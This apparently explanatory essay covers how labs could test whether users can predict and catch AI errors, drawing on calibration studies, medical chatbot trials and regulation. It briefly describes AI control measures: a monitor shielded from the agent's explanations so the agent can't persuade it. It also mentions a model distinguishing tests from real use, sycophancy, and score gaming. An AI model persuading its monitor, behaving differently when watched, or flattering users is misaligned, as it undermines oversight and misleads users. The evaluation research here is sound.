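In Anthropic's auto mode, a model checks each of the coding agent's actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic also gave it the explanations and the results of earlier commands, it became worse at spotting actions the user hadn't authorised. A programmer who reads only the agent's final report judges the work by the agent's explanation, without seeing what the agent did.

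## Testing whether failures can be predicted before release

A programmer who can't check all of an agent's work has to choose which parts to check. The agent's confidence scores could guide her, if they are lower for work that is wrong. A separate program might predict failures from the task, or she might learn to predict them herself after enough experience with the agent. A laboratory could test all three methods before it releases a model. It would need to test them separately, because good confidence scores don't help users who ignore them or who can't do the doubtful tasks any better than the agent.

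### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The two invented models below are both calibrated, but only Model B discriminates.

| Per 100 cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 80 |
| Stated confidence | 90% on every case | 95% on 80 cases, 20% on the other 20 |
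| Right at each level of confidence | 90 of 100 | 76 of 80, and 4 of 20 |
| Errors found by checking 20 cases | 2 on average | 16 |
| Errors left | 8 on average | 4 |

Model A reports the same confidence for every case, so a reviewer with time to check 20 cases has to pick them at random. Model B reports low confidence on 20 cases, so she checks those. Model B makes twice as many errors as Model A, but half as many remain after review if she corrects every error in the cases she checks.

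The usual score for discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Model B has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which make 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,216 pairs and the two are tied in 368, so the score is (1,216 + 184) / 1,600, or 0.875.

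Researchers also use the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. In the version used below, it is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Model A scores 0.91 and Model B 0.93. But a model that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% confidence scores 0.99, although its confidence can't help anyone find its errors. A rising Brier score may therefore reflect only greater accuracy.

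### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and chose twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the researchers measured |
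|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

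Each agent attempted every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

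Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Many newer agents are therefore becoming more like Model A, with confidence that matches their average success rate but doesn't show which tasks they got wrong.

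The improvement on τ-bench also started from a very low baseline. For most models, setting aside low-confidence tasks worked no better than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These results are imprecise because there were only 26 tasks, so an agent that failed a fifth of them had only about five failures.

The way the researchers score consistency may account for some of the lag behind accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task,

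consistency on that task = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that fails all five attempts gets the maximum consistency score of 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five gets 0.04. A better model can therefore score lower on consistency because it sometimes solves a task that its predecessor always failed. This is still a real problem for a user, who could have learned from the predecessor's constant failure to do that task herself. Robustness to tool failures and format changes was already close to the maximum for most models, so it had little room to improve.

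None of the twelve measures tests whether users can foresee failures. The agents rated their confidence after finishing each task, so the ratings could help someone decide which results to review, but not which tasks to hand over. They also come too late to stop a wrong refund. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that agents need less reliability when a person approves their output, since an inconsistent suggestion is then "merely annoying, not dangerous". That depends on the person catching the bad suggestion, and Anthropic's hired testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

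### Forecasting failures from the task

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. It describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, while two others fail in patterns that no simple rule captures. Passengers who understood the first car could use it on straight roads and refuse it on mountain passes, a choice they couldn't make from the average alone.

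The paper proposes building a second system to predict when an AI will fail. For a car, it might use the route, weather and traffic to estimate the chance of a safe arrival. This forecast can be made before the AI starts work, unlike the confidence ratings in the Princeton study. It also doesn't depend on the AI's judgment of itself, so an outside organisation could produce it.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built forecasters of this kind for 15 language models. Some of these researchers also worked on the 2024 study that found newer models still failing at easy sums. The team wrote 18 scales to measure what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or an understanding of what other people believe. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales, and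 on how easy the answer was to guess. For each of the 15 models, a program learned which combinations of demands tended to go with failure.

The table shows how well the forecasts separated successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two columns cover tasks and whole benchmarks, respectively, that were not in the forecaster's training data.

| | Questions right | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
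|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average of 15 models, weighted by accuracy | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The forecasts were also well calibrated. On average, predicted and actual success rates differed by 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a reviewer checks the fifth that the forecaster rates as riskiest. If the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the reviewer sees about 59% of the errors with a forecaster that scores 0.81, and about 49% with one that scores 0.75. Both are large improvements on the 20% she would see by checking at random, but they leave 40% to 50% of the errors unchecked.

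o1 was more accurate than GPT-4o but harder to forecast, especially on new benchmarks, where forecasts for the other models that reason step by step worsened similarly. The researchers think their data contained too few very hard questions to show where strong models fail. If so, forecasting each new generation of models will require harder questions. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not apply to 2026 models.

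Benchmark questions also contain all the information needed to answer them, but users often leave out something important. A forecast based on the complete question would then be too optimistic.

### Medical chatbots with and without users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 British adults. The Oxford-led team gave them written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

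| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without an assigned chatbot. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, and the chatbots made no significant difference to that rate.

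Participants lost the benefit of the models' knowledge at two points. First, they often didn't describe the whole problem. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added any symptoms. Second, even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their final answer. Choosing was hard because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, so their answers were only slightly more accurate than the chatbots' suggestions.

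Models that did better alone had no clear advantage in conversation. When the three models worked alone, Llama 3 was almost perfect at naming relevant conditions and Command R+ was the weakest. Command R+ brought up a relevant condition most often when talking to people, but the margins of error overlap, so this reversal could be chance.

The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their scores were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard to diagnose, and only weakly related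 to which ones led people to choose the wrong course of action. A laboratory that relied on either test would have expected much better results than people got.

The participants were not ill, and they might have described real symptoms of their own more fully. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues don't know whether better models would close the gap or widen it.

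Tests without users can also make a model look worse than it is. Another study reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the study had made the chatbot pick from four options and forbidden it to ask questions. They ran five newer models on 17 scenarios and found that the models judged urgency better when the messages were worded as a patient might word them. But this experiment had no real patients either, so it can't show what people would leave out or whether they would follow the advice.

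*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) suggests testing the part of a consultation before the case is well described, by checking whether the model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. Doctors have long valued this stage, and the paper cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

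Citations may make experts more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted 77% of its correct advice but resisted only 35% of its wrong advice. When they saw no such support, they adopted 34% of the correct advice and resisted 92% of the wrong advice. The physicians judged the sources themselves and may have been readier to see support for answers they already found plausible, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A laboratory that adds citations to help people check answers should still measure whether people catch more errors as a result.

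### System cards and legal requirements

Laboratories publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports less hallucination (making up facts) and less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than in the previous version. According to the outside summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the card for Claude Mythos Preview treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers hacking ability and catastrophic risk, with outside testing by METR. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports alignment tests and acknowledges that the model's behaviour is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

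These results describe the model. A hallucination rate doesn't measure how many false answers users catch, and a calibration score doesn't measure whether users notice the uncertainty the model expresses or act on it.

Test results also depend on the reasoning setting. According to OpenAI's August 2026 card for GPT-5.6, the company tests safety at the lowest settings, which most people use, and capabilities at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are reasonable, but someone who reads the capability scores and then uses a low setting will expect too much of the model.

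European law goes further for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring and medicine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Companies must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and a company could provide a warning and a stop button without knowing how often people use them in time.

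Medical regulators come closer to asking developers to test the human and model together. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under one of them, when a person is involved, developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team rather than the model in isolation. The principles are not binding. They also may not cover a general chatbot, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms, because a product usually counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use.

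### A test that a laboratory could run

A laboratory couldn't test every use of a general-purpose model, but it could choose a few jobs in which people already act on the model's output and mistakes can do serious harm, such as medical advice, contract review and approving an agent's commands. For each job, it would recruit people like the actual users and randomly give them the old model or the new one, at the settings most customers use. Some should be experienced users of the old model, since low compatibility between the two models would harm them most.

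Before seeing each answer, half of the participants would estimate the chance that the model will get it right. The laboratory could score these estimates in the same way as a model's confidence. Only half should do this, because making an estimate may lead people to check more carefully. The laboratory would also record the model's own confidence and an outside forecast for the same tasks. Comparing these with the participants' estimates would show whether users are missing available warnings or whether no warnings are available.

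The main result would be the joint error rate for each model. The laboratory should also report the catch rate, how often people overturn right answers, and the most harmful errors separately. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 cancer care decisions and shows why a single score isn't enough. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which the paper describes as tuned for decisiveness, made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the seven more cautious models, without scoring higher overall.

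Most tasks should be a random sample of real requests, which shows how often errors get through. A smaller set should come from the new model's known failures, as in Joint Activity Testing, to find the kinds of error that people rarely catch.

With 200 model errors, the laboratory could estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 80% to 60%, but not to distinguish 2.0 uncaught errors per 100 tasks from 2.4. If the new model is wrong on 4% of tasks, the laboratory would need about 5,000 tasks to collect 200 errors. At five minutes per task and $40 an hour, roughly what Dell'Acqua paid his recruiters, this would cost about $17,000 for one job and one model. Doctors and lawyers would cost several times more, and the laboratory would need extra participants because errors seen by the same person aren't independent.

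If the new model clearly raised the joint error rate, the laboratory could withhold it for that job, warn users about the tasks it gets wrong, or change how it shows its answers, and then repeat the test.

### Objections to the test

The cost objection is weak for a large laboratory testing a model that is wrong on 4% of tasks, but it gets stronger as models improve. A model that is wrong on 0.1% of tasks would need 200,000 tasks to produce 200 errors, which would cost about $670,000. The laboratory could save money by adding known failures, but participants would then see errors more often than real users do and would probably catch a larger share of them.

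Forecasting tools need far fewer resources than trials with people. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built a forecaster that trains in four seconds on a laptop chip once a model has answered the test questions. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) aims to predict a new model's success on particular questions after testing it on very few. Such tools could help choose which cases to give people, but the Oxford-led trial makes it hard to justify replacing people with them or with simulated users.

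Testing also delays the update, so people keep using the old model, which may be worse. Suppose they give it a million tasks a week. An update that cuts uncaught errors from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100 tasks would prevent 12,000 errors a week, so a two-week delay would let through 24,000. An update that raises the rate to 2.4 would add 4,000 errors a week, or 208,000 if nobody noticed for a year. With these figures, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance that the update is harmful exceeds about 10%. The laboratory can avoid most of the delay by running the test alongside its other safety tests, or by releasing the model to a small share of users first.

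Laboratories could also game a test of predictability by retraining Model A to fail ten tasks it used to get right and to state 0% confidence on them. Its discrimination score would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, although the model would be strictly worse. The joint error rate would reveal this, since a reviewer who checks 20 cases would leave 8.9 errors on average instead of 8. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, or use good scores to justify releasing a model too early. An outside tester with new, secret cases would make gaming harder.

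A model might also behave differently in a test than in real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes the two, though so far with only modest effects on behaviour. A test built from real users' requests should be harder for a model to recognise than a standard benchmark.

The most serious limitation is that users change. A two-week test can't show what happens after six months without a visible failure, when people may have stopped checking or may have learned where the model goes wrong. A good result before release is evidence only about new users and those who have just switched, so the laboratory would have to repeat the measurement after release. It could plant errors in ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its testers, provided that software stops any planted error that people approve.

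Finally, a predictable model may fail more often. A model that is always wrong is perfectly predictable and useless. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system with expected failures to one whose failures are rare but surprising. Whether they are right depends on how many of the expected failures someone can deal with. For Models A and B:

| Cases the reviewer can check per 100 | Errors left with Model A | Errors left with Model B |
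|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 12 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.5 |

Model B is better only if the reviewer can check at least 15 cases and can do the tasks that Model B gets wrong. If she could correct only half of the errors she checks, 20 checks would leave 12 errors with Model B and nine with Model A. Being able to predict a model's failures therefore helps least on work that its users couldn't do well themselves.
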